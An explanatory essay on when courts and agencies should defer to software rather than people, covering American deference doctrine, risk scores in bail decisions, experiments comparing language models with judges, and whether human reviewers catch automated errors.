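# When courts and regulators should defer more, or less, to computers than to people

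## What is a hybrid legal system, and what does deferring to a computer mean?

A hybrid legal system is one in which people and software share the work of deciding cases. Many countries already have one in some form. Cameras catch speeding drivers, benefits offices run claims through matching programs, and some judges see a computed risk score before they set bail. Lawmakers and courts have to decide how much weight to give the software's output, and whether to give it more or less than they would give a human official, witness or judge in the same position.

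Suppose a federal agency pays a housing benefit to people who earn less than $2,000 a month, and uses a program to check claimants against payroll records. The program finds a record of $2,600 in March earnings for a claimant named Ana Ruiz, and the agency stops her payments. Ruiz says that she earned $1,500 cleaning houses for cash, and that the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name. Her only evidence is a notebook of her hours. A hearing judge who assumes the match is correct until Ruiz shows a fault in the program will rule against her, because she has no way to examine it. On the same facts, a judge who treats the match as one piece of evidence, and asks the agency how often such matches are wrong, may well rule for her.

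Deference is the weight a court, regulator or official gives to another's decision instead of deciding the matter afresh. It ranges from polite attention to an obligation to obey. It matters only when the court, regulator or official would otherwise have decided differently.

### Four relations between people and software

Ruiz's dispute could put the computer in any of four positions, and the lever that sets its weight is different in each.

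In the hearing above, the program supplies evidence. The lever is the presumption, and in particular the rebuttable presumption, which is something a court takes as true until a party produces evidence against it. Whoever has to produce that evidence bears the cost of the program's secrecy. (A presumption that computers work properly helped British prosecutors convict Post Office branch managers on figures from faulty accounting software.)

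Now suppose the program stops the payments without any official opening the file, so the decision is fully automated. When Ruiz sues, the court is reviewing the agency's action, and how much it defers depends on the standard of review, the rule for how closely a court re-examines someone else's decision.

A caseworker may instead see the match on her screen and make the decision herself. The software's output is then advice, and its weight depends on whether she must follow it, may override it, or may override it only with written reasons. How often she actually overrides it matters as much as the rule. If she is free to override the program but does so only once in a thousand files, she gives it about as much weight as if she had to follow it, which is fine if the program is good enough to justify that.

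The last possibility is that the agency sends such disputes to a website where software reads both sides' documents and issues the result. This is online dispute resolution with no human decider. How much the law defers to the software depends on how final the result is, which means whether Ruiz can appeal to a person, on what grounds and by what date. If she can have a judge decide the case afresh, the software's ruling has little legal weight. It may still settle most disputes, because many people never appeal.

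Real cases tend to pass through several of these relations, with each decision deferring to the one before. The caseworker accepts the match because the program is usually right. The hearing judge accepts the caseworker's finding because a trained official made it, and the court upholds the hearing judge's decision because he heard the evidence. Each may have acted sensibly, yet nobody has checked whether there are two women called Ana Ruiz.

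### Trusting the machine and trusting the agency

When the court upholds the denial, it may be deferring to the program or to the agency that chose, tested and runs it. Confidence in the program depends on its error rate, so Ruiz can challenge it by showing that common names produce false matches. Confidence in the agency depends partly on how carefully its staff tested the program and partly on the legal authority Congress gave it to make this decision. The agency keeps that authority even if the program turns out to be mediocre.

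In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the law professor Caputo (2026) proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would defer to agencies that have tested their AI tools against set standards. He also recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens said "When I get so confused, I go with the agency" while the Supreme Court was deliberating over a technical pollution case in the 1980s.

That is a reasonable policy as long as somebody at the agency understands the software, which is less certain when the agency bought it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that outside contractors were involved in 72% of the federal AI systems in full use for which agencies had disclosed who built them. An agency can know exactly what a program is for and very little about how it works, so its expertise in housing benefits doesn't show a court that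 it understands record matching.

### How closely American courts look

The American rules for reviewing agencies' decisions come mostly from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and are set out in the U.S. Code (2011). Where the facts are "subject to trial de novo", the court decides them afresh. Findings that an agency made after a formal hearing stand unless they lack "substantial evidence". An agency's policy choices and uses of discretion (an official's freedom to choose among several lawful outcomes) stand unless they are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that last test, the court checks whether the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned its way to the result, even if the court would have chosen differently.

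Substantial evidence is a low standard. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court described it as "more than a mere scintilla", enough that a reasonable mind might accept the conclusion. A judge can think a finding is probably wrong and still have to uphold it. The case also closely parallels the problem of secret software, but with a human expert. Biestek had applied for disability benefits, and the expert testified about how many jobs were open to him. His lawyer asked for the private surveys behind her testimony. She refused, and the hearing judge relied on her testimony anyway. The Supreme Court held that her refusal did not automatically prevent the testimony from counting as substantial evidence. A claimant can still argue that undisclosed data make particular testimony too weak to rely on, but the government is likely to cite *Biestek* against someone in Ruiz's position,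 facing a vendor that will not disclose its matching method.

Much confusion about deference today comes from the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay up to $710 a day for observers on their boats. Lower courts upheld the rule under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now find the best reading themselves.

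The decision concerned how courts read statutes and left in place their deference to agencies' findings of fact. The Court noted that the 1946 Act itself requires deferential review of agency factfinding and policymaking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), Congress can still give an agency discretion, including the power to define a statutory term. Courts can also still give weight to an agency's reading based on its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency, a practice that goes back to *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Judges may come to rely more on both, in which case agencies would lose fewer cases than the headlines suggested.

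The Supreme Court's ruling of March 4, 2026, in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* shows how much deference is left. The question was whether the harm an asylum seeker feared amounted to "persecution", which is partly a matter of fact and partly of law. Six federal appeals courts had been deciding it afresh and five had been deferring (Valdez, 2026, *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access*). All nine justices chose deference. To win in court, an applicant needs evidence "so compelling that no reasonable factfinder could fail" to find the fear of persecution (Dallas, 2026, *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*). The applicants had invoked *Loper Bright*, but the Court rejected the argument in a footnote (The Regulatory Review, 2026, *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted*).

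How much a court should defer to an agency's software depends largely on whether the software got the law or the facts wrong. If the program counts a gift from Ruiz's sister as income, someone has built a reading of the word "income" into it, and after *Loper Bright* a court should decide that question without deferring. If the program picked the wrong Ana Ruiz, the error is one of fact and the lenient test applies. A court can usually tell these errors apart when the program follows hand-written rules. It may not be able to when the program is a model trained on past decisions, because no line of code defines income and the model's reading of the statute is spread through the same numbers that produce its finding.

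*Loper Bright* rests on two grounds, and better software could weaken only the second. The first is the text of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act, under which the reviewing court decides "all relevant questions of law". The second is the Court's view that courts have special competence in resolving ambiguous statutes and agencies do not, a comparison that could change if one side improved. The government also argued that deference keeps the law uniform, but the Court saw little value in applying a wrong reading uniformly. People who recommend software for its consistency will have to answer the same objection.

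### Wu's forecast of hybrid courts

None of these doctrines covers how the work should be divided in the first place. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, made an influential attempt to answer that question in his 2019 paper *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* To explore whether software would displace courts, he looked at the control of hate speech on Facebook and Twitter, where software had already taken over work that courts once did.

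Until about 2016, Facebook and Twitter mostly left speech alone. Under criticism over harassment, election interference and violence abroad, they began removing much more of it, at a volume no court could handle. Facebook's filters blocked some material before anyone could post it. Software and users flagged other posts, one of some 15,000 human reviewers ruled on them, and the author of a removed post could appeal to another person. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that of the ISIS and Al Qaeda material the company took down, AI flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. Twitter's figure for rule-breaking content of every kind was 38 percent.

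The remaining cases were hard because their meaning depended on context. "Kill all men" might be hate speech, a joke or a feminist term of art, depending on who wrote it and where. Both companies set up internal groups to debate such questions. Facebook also announced a board of about forty outsiders, sitting in panels of three, who could overrule the company in a given case but could not rewrite its rules. Wu thought these firms were reinventing the court, even though they had strong commercial reasons to prefer software.

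Wu's argument rests on comparative advantage. Software is fast and cheap, and it can prevent a violation where law can only punish one afterwards. People, he argued, are better at deciding hard cases and at making litigants feel heard, which helps litigants accept a loss. Wu counted a case as hard if software missed the context ("I'm going to kill my husband" is usually not a threat), if values conflicted or the rule led to an absurd result, or if the stakes were very high. He therefore thought courts should automate routine motions and filings and keep judges for the rest. He called the use of software for bail and sentencing, as in several American states, "exactly backward". He wanted designers to build software that assists people, as an autopilot assists a pilot, rather than software that replaces them, as a self-driving car replaces a driver.

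Wu acknowledged that a hybrid system could fail. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh had argued that the preference for human judges may fade once software writes good decisions, and Wu partly agreed. He also took seriously a warning from Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman that keeping a person in the system might preserve its public legitimacy but lose the efficiency and uniformity that were the reason for automating. Wu thought the worst hybrid would pair brutal software with a token human who is there to placate people. The outcome therefore depends largely on who decides which cases reach a person, but Wu offered little on this beyond an analogy to how appellate courts choose their cases.

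Wu's essay is a forecast written before capable language models existed. He described the software of his day as able to follow rules and copy existing patterns, "but that's about it". Current models can easily interpret a figurative threat in context, so his first reason for calling a case hard mostly no longer applies. The other two are still more convincing. Wu found a fully automated death sentence hard to imagine, even if software were better than a jury at telling guilt from innocence, because so much is at stake, and better software does not lower the stakes. His evidence also comes from private companies that write their own rules, so it is a weak guide to what a court may lawfully delegate to software.

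### How much official AI there is

Wu was right, at least, about the spread of hybrids. The US government's 2025 inventory of its AI uses lists 3,611, of which agencies class 445 as high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services has the most uses overall, with 447, according to Government Executive (2026). Brookings found that 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half of its list, support benefits processing and other services to the public.

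The total includes planned and retired systems and leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* counts 1,818 as deployed or piloted. FedScoop gives the final 2024 figure as 2,133, which makes the growth 69%, not the doubling from 1,757 that Global Government Forum reports. Some of the growth comes from changes in what agencies list. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, largely because it began to list research projects. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, lowers the count by excusing agencies from itemizing many off-the-shelf commercial products unless the use is high-impact. The total also doesn't measure how much each system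 is used, since one entry may affect millions of claims and another none.

The high-impact label is the part that bears on deference. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that serves as "the principal basis" for such outcomes. Brookings traced 32 uses that lost their flag between the two editions, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact and then ruled that they were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop that when AI informs a human decision, it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI is the principal basis.

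She has a point, because the label now depends on how much weight officials give the software, and the agencies judge that for themselves. A caseworker who approves every match can truthfully say she made the decision. Even when agencies accept the label, more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use lack some of the required public information about safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals, by Brookings' count. A judge deciding how far to trust one of those systems would often not find the answer in the inventory.

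## How do computers compare with people at legal decisions?

Computers and people are easiest to compare on decisions that depend on a forecast, because later events show who was right. Bail is the best-studied example. A judge has to predict whether a defendant, if released, will return for trial, and the court later learns whether those it released came back.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2018. They used records from New York, where the law required judges to set bail according to the risk that a defendant would flee. They trained a program to predict that risk from facts in the file, such as the current charge and the criminal record. Then they simulated what would have happened if courts had released the people the program ranked as least likely to flee.

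*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judging, reports that following the program could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Crime here mostly means failing to appear in court. The program could also have narrowed racial disparities while achieving these results.

The judges struggled most with risky defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people on minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people on serious ones. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole risk range instead of starting with the riskiest. Even a model that Kleinberg's team trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their usual policy without their day-to-day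 lapses.

### The missing outcomes

All of these estimates are difficult to make because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A strict judge releases 60 and jails 40, and 12 of the 60 (20%) miss court. A program would have released all 100. If the 40 in jail are just like the 60, releasing them would have added 8 absences, for a total of 20. But the judge, unlike the program, saw the defendants, and some of the 40 may have told her that they were about to leave the state. If half of the 40 would have missed court, the total is 32, and the program looks much worse.

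Kleinberg's team partly got around this problem because New York assigned cases to judges at random. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each get 100 defendants whose files look alike. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 12 miss court, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 20 miss court. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, his 20 extra releases led to 8 extra absences, a rate of 40%. That is higher than the 20% rate among the defendants the strict judge would release, which suggests that she noticed something the files left out. This comparison provides no evidence about the last 20 defendants, whom both judges would jail. If they also have a 40% risk, releasing all 100 would lead to 28 absences. If all of them would miss court, it would lead to 40. Kleinberg's team tried several assumptions about this last group, but the group's outcomes were still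 simulated rather than observed.

Researchers can check what happened to people whom the judge released but a program would have jailed. They can't check what people whom the judge jailed would have done if a program had released them. They therefore know more about the harm a program might do by releasing people like those whom judges release than by releasing others.

*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) tried five ways of filling in the missing outcomes, and notes that all such methods rely on assumptions nobody can verify. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem extends well beyond bail, to most decisions that screen people in or out. Regulators face a similar problem. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite an estimate that software could raise the number of water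 polluters that inspectors catch by as much as 600%, but a regulator learns about violations mostly at the plants it inspects.

A judge may also have aims besides prediction, such as keeping a working parent out of jail, and a "wrong" release made for that reason isn't a failed forecast. Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. He estimated, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with a program where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to people. Replacing judges everywhere gave an ambiguous result that depended on how one weighs jail against crime. This may be the more useful finding for deciding when to defer, since it supports trusting a program in some identifiable cases without trusting it in all of them.

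### The scores that courts actually use

Most courts don't have a program like Kleinberg's. The Public Safety Assessment, a common American bail tool, adds up nine factors with rounded weights, which someone could do on paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They also found mixed evidence that machine learning beats the older methods, perhaps because a short list of facts such as age and past convictions contains few patterns that the older methods miss.

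Plain accuracy is a poor measure of tools that predict reoffending. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time but useless. Researchers usually report the area under the curve instead, which is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than one who did not. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. A review of six American pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73, and large studies of sentencing tools found values from 0.57 to 0.75. A typical tool therefore ranks such a pair correctly about two times in three, which is well above chance but still leaves many errors. The outcome data also contain errors, because many studies count rearrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

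Against real judges, such a score can lose. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, and compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with what judges decided without seeing them. Where the two disagreed, the recommendations tended to be harsher. They also misclassified more people than the judges did, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. (Whether judges decide better after seeing the score is a separate question.)

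Laboratory studies are mixed too. In one, ordinary people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but they learned after each guess whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and people in similar studies did considerably worse without it.

### A language model hears a war crimes appeal

Forecasting is a small part of what judges do. Legal reasoning is harder to compare, and the best evidence comes from giving language models cases that researchers had already given to judges.

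In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. The defendant was a general who had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether aiding a crime requires help "specifically directed" at it. Half of the judges got an earlier ruling that favored upholding the conviction, and half got one that favored reversing it. The researchers also varied the defendant, who was either a Croat who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal.

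The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the choice of defendant did. The rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. None of the judges mentioned this effect in their written reasons. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant's character. The precedent affected the model's rulings, but the defendant's character had no significant effect. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, while the judges upheld it about 40% of the time. Three judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite ruling to the one they made, which GPT-4o never did.

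Posner and Saran's figures imply that GPT-4o did not follow precedent consistently, since it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favored reversal. They suspect that it leaned toward affirming whatever the lower court had decided. GPT-4o also read summaries of the documents that were too long for it, and these may have left out details that made a defendant likable. Some later models that could read everything, including Llama 4 Scout, did respond to sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro also read everything, but it followed the precedent and showed no sympathy effect.

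### A car accident in Kansas

A war crimes appeal is an unusual way to test ordinary judging. For their next experiment, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a routine accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured while her friend is driving, and her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

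Some judges sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which of the two friends was more sympathetic.

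| Decision-maker | Followed the law as the experiment defined it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 was right in all 200 runs, and its written reasons were sound. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favored the more sympathetic party. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, so software can probably now do this kind of exercise reliably, where the facts are settled and the relevant authorities are attached.

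The judges' 52% is a little less embarrassing than it looks, partly because they had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 followed the law, and two of the three who didn't cited a public policy exception to avoid the damages cap. The other 48 judges had the South Dakota test, and only 22 of them gave the expected answer. Posner and Saran doubt that this test has a single right answer, since it lists several contacts to weigh, including the place of injury. That would not excuse 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer, because they made a plain mistake. They looked at where the parties lived at the time of the lawsuit, but the test depends on where they lived at the time of the accident.

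### Is strict rule-following a merit?

Legal scholars call judges formalists if they apply the rules whatever the result, and realists if they also weigh fairness and consequences. The models were mostly formalists. Posner and Saran are reluctant to call that better judging, mainly because 91 law students who took the war crimes test decided it much as GPT-4o did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

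This argument is weaker than it sounds. The experiment tested whether people can apply a precedent without being swayed by how likable the defendant is, and students may be better at that than judges. Students would make poor judges because they have never run a trial or questioned a witness, but the experiment didn't test those skills.

The realist argument is stronger. Judges bend rules to avoid absurd or cruel results, and people may accept the law partly because judges do so. The accident case fits this argument fairly well. Judges applied the damages cap 31% of the time, but would have applied it 46% of the time if they had followed the law. The sample is too small to prove that they were avoiding the cap, but a decent judge might look for a way around a rule that takes two-thirds of a disfigured woman's award. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps.

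The war crimes case is a poor example of practical wisdom. Remorse after a war has little to do with the legal definition of aiding a crime, and judges who relied on remorse without saying so gave the losing side no stated reasoning to challenge on appeal. Bail in New York raises a similar problem. The legislature had told judges to look at flight risk, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge. The legislature had considered those factors and left them out, which weakens the case for calling the judges' use of them practical wisdom.

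Strict rule-following seems good when lawmakers deliberately narrowed the question to be decided, and bad when the rule produces a result they would have rejected. It also makes bad rules easier to notice. If software applies a harsh cap to everybody, the legislature will hear about it, whereas judges who quietly avoid the cap in some cases can keep it on the books for decades. But the cap will still harm people whose cases are decided before the legislature repeals it.

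Telling a model to be flexible may not easily make it so. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and gave policy reasons for the precedent.

### What accuracy leaves open

Measuring accuracy on a legal problem requires a correct answer to compare against. Klerman and Spamann had one because they wrote the problem, though the South Dakota half of it is open to dispute. Real appeals often reach a court because good lawyers disagree about the law, and if a model and a judge differ on such a case, nobody can say which one is wrong. Posner would leave close calls to people, saying "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

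Other disagreements are about values. Two judges can agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court but disagree about whether that justifies jail, and a better forecast won't settle it. People also disagree about what makes a tool fair to different groups. One standard requires that people whom the tool labels high-risk reoffend equally often in every group. Another requires that the tool give that label to the same share of future reoffenders in every group, and likewise for people who won't reoffend. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no realistic tool can meet both standards, so somebody has to choose between them. Some judges and scholars hope that language models can supply neutral evidence of what a law's words mean. Pruss and Allen call this a false promise in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Somebody must still decide whether ordinary usage should control the case,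 and that is a legal choice.

Posner and Saran's two experiments give no reason to prefer either computers or judges when testimony is disputed. In both, the facts came from an agreed statement or an earlier judge's findings, so neither the models nor the judges had to decide who was lying. Ana Ruiz's case depends on that decision, because her notebook of cash earnings is useful evidence only if she is telling the truth. No later event will show whether the hearing judge was right about her honesty, the way a missed court date shows whether a judge was right about a defendant in a bail case. People aren't necessarily better than computers at this, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list a defendant's demeanor among the cues that can mislead judges.

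*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes a narrower case for human judgment, arguing that people should be able to override a program when it lacks relevant information or its data contain errors. One such error would be a payroll record that belongs to a different Ana Ruiz.

### The same error many times over

In the accident experiment, GPT-4.1 scored 50% and the judges 52%, but they made different kinds of errors. The judges' errors were scattered across the different versions of the case, while GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it treated the parties' home state as decisive whatever the law said. The scores alone are therefore not enough to decide how much a court should trust each.

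Suppose the housing agency checks 10,000 eligible claimants once a year, and 500 of them share a name with someone who earns too much to qualify. Caseworkers wrongly cut off 5% of claimants, or 500 a year, more or less at random. The program also wrongly cuts off 500 a year, but they are always the 500 with shared names.

If everyone gets back on the rolls between checks, each method makes 2,500 errors in five years. The caseworkers' errors affect about 2,260 different people, most of them once, while the program's affect the same 500 people five times each. Ruiz's risk of an error in any one year is 5% with the caseworkers and 100% with the program.

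Repeating a review also corrects more errors when people do it. If another caseworker independently rechecks the year's 500 wrongful denials, with the same 5% error rate, only 25 remain, while rerunning the program leaves all 500 in place.

Software can also fail everyone at once. A program might make no errors in most years but have a one-in-twenty chance each year of a faulty update that cuts off all 10,000 claimants. Its average error rate is also 5%. The caseworkers will almost never make many more than 570 errors in a year, but this program will occasionally make 10,000.

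Coglianese and Lai argue that fixing one common algorithm may be easier than retraining a large staff. Once somebody notices the repeated error, the agency can start matching dates of birth as well as names. That would permanently eliminate nearly all of the algorithm's 500 errors, while the caseworkers would make about 500 more next year.

Coglianese and Lai argue more broadly that people do this work badly. Officials get tired, forget things and favor evidence that confirms what they already think. The results of disability claims differ markedly from one official to another, and criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race. They write that such limitations "almost singlehandedly make the case" for government use of AI. That goes too far, since human failings show only that there is room for improvement, and the Dane County score shows that a particular tool may not provide it. They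 are more convincing when they tell agencies to compare each tool with the people who now do that task.

Human errors are also less random than I assumed in my example of the caseworkers. New York's judges as a group gave too much weight to the current charge. Racial bias in sentencing is also an error that many people repeat, and it can't be fixed by correcting a single line of code. Some software is also inconsistent. Posner and Saran cite a test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 often gave different answers when asked the same legal question again. Some models changed their answers on up to half of the questions.

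The judge in Ruiz's case therefore learns very little from an overall error rate. She needs the error rate among claimants who share a name with someone on the payroll records. In this example that rate is 100%, even if the agency reports an overall rate of 5%, which sounds no worse than a caseworker's.

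## Do people who review a computer's decisions catch its errors?

The usual legal safeguard against a program's errors is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve the software's output before it takes effect. Many laws on automated decisions require one. A reviewer can reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so whether review helps depends on which decisions she reverses.

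### When overriding helps

Suppose a program decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer overrides 150 of its decisions, correcting 60 errors but also changing 90 decisions that were right. That leaves 100 − 60 + 90 = 130 errors, 30 more than without review. If she overrides only 100 decisions, still correcting 60 errors but introducing just 40, the total falls to 80.

Overriding a computer's decision removes an error if the decision was wrong and adds one if it was right. If all errors are equally harmful, overrides help overall only if the computer was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

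That is a hard test to pass. The reviewer who made things worse was fairly skilled, since she caught 60% of the errors. The decisions she overrode were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the whole pile, so she did four times better than someone picking files at random. (The test is harder still where there are more than two possible answers, such as the amount of a benefit, because she may replace one wrong figure with another.)

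It also gets harder as the program improves. The same reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions and mistakenly rejects 10% of right ones. If those rates stay fixed, her effect depends on how good the program is:

| Program's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 160 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 106 |

An agency that buys better software but keeps its old review procedure could make five times as many errors as the software would alone.

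Errors rarely do equal harm, though. Suppose that wrongly stopping an eligible person's housing money does five times as much harm as wrongly paying an ineligible one. Let p be the chance that the program was wrong. Overriding a denial prevents 5p units of harm on average and causes 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when p is above 1/6. Overriding an approval is worthwhile only when p is above 5/6. In general, p must exceed C/(C + F), where F is the harm from the error that the reviewer would fix and C is the harm from the error she would cause if the program was right.

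By this measure, the reviewer with 150 overrides may have done well. She prevented 300 units of harm and caused 90 if she turned 150 denials into payments, but prevented only 60 and caused 450 if she turned 150 payments into denials. An agency that weighs errors this way should let caseworkers restore payments on fairly slim evidence, but require strong evidence before they stop payments that the program approved. A law that only requires a human to review the output doesn't distinguish between restoring payments and stopping them.

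### Trusting the computer too much and too little

Reviewers can fail in two opposite ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. It is a natural response to a program that is usually right. A caseworker who has checked 200 matches without finding an error will probably check the next one less carefully. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a computer's output even where it is more accurate than a person's judgment. It often sets in after people see a program make a mistake they think no person would make.

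The same office, or the same caseworker, can trust a program too much in some cases and too little in others. A caseworker with a backlog may approve matches against strangers without checking them, then reject a correct match against a claimant she has interviewed and liked. One absurd match, such as one with a man who died in 1987, might make the whole office distrust the program for a month, until the backlog forces everyone to start approving matches again.

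The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. The first two used 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third 1,345 civil servants. Participants assessed teachers and received a prediction of the teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert in any of the three experiments.

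This offers limited reassurance because the experiments compared two sources of advice, and people may follow both too readily. A reviewer who accepts bad advice regardless of its source will still miss the computer's errors.

The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If so, officials may become less alert to it over time.

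*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not change the officers' trust in them, which is a problem for regulators who hope that explanations will make review effective.

This selective trust explains how automation bias and algorithm aversion can coexist. An officer accepts the computer's advice in one file and rejects it in the next, depending on what she already thought. She may catch mistakes she wouldn't have made herself, but she will miss the ones she shares with the program. If the caseworker and the program both treat people who work for cash as likely cheats, her review won't help Ruiz much.

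### What judges do with a risk score

Judges ought to be better reviewers than most, since they have legal authority, job security and a habit of making up their own minds. Good evidence from several courts shows how judges respond to a computer's advice.

The Dane County researchers also randomly chose which bail cases came with the Public Safety Assessment, to test whether it helps Wisconsin's judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyzes 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. Judges agreed with the assessment's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and 75.5% when they had, so seeing it increased agreement by about one case in eighteen.

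Giving judges the score did not detectably change their error rate. Advice reduces errors only if it is right in more than half of the cases where it changes the judge's mind, so the unchanged error rate suggests that the score was right in roughly half of those cases.

Judges who saw the score still departed from it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. These overrides seem to have helped overall, since the score alone did worse than judges. The difference is clearest for violent crime, but only 5% of cases led to a new violent offense, so almost any lenient judge would beat a harsh score on that measure. For missed court dates, the data favor judges over the score if needlessly demanding bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive.

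*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial of the same tool in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Utah's judges decided without a hearing, based on the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. They overrode the score far more often than the Wisconsin judges did, even though they knew less about each defendant than a judge at a live hearing would. They disagreed with the score in 52% of cases even after seeing it.

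Most of these disagreements ran in the opposite direction from Wisconsin's. The recommendation was to release but the judge demanded cash bail in 52.7% of all cases when judges did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. Judges who saw a recommendation to release followed it only 28% of the time.

The judges may have noticed something the score missed. When judges did not see the score, 14% of defendants who had to post cash although the score recommended release were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the score would release. But nobody knows how many of the other 86% would have been rearrested if the judge had let them go. Imai and colleagues find that showing judges the score improved decisions if one counts cash bail as a serious harm in itself, but the advantage can disappear if one does not.

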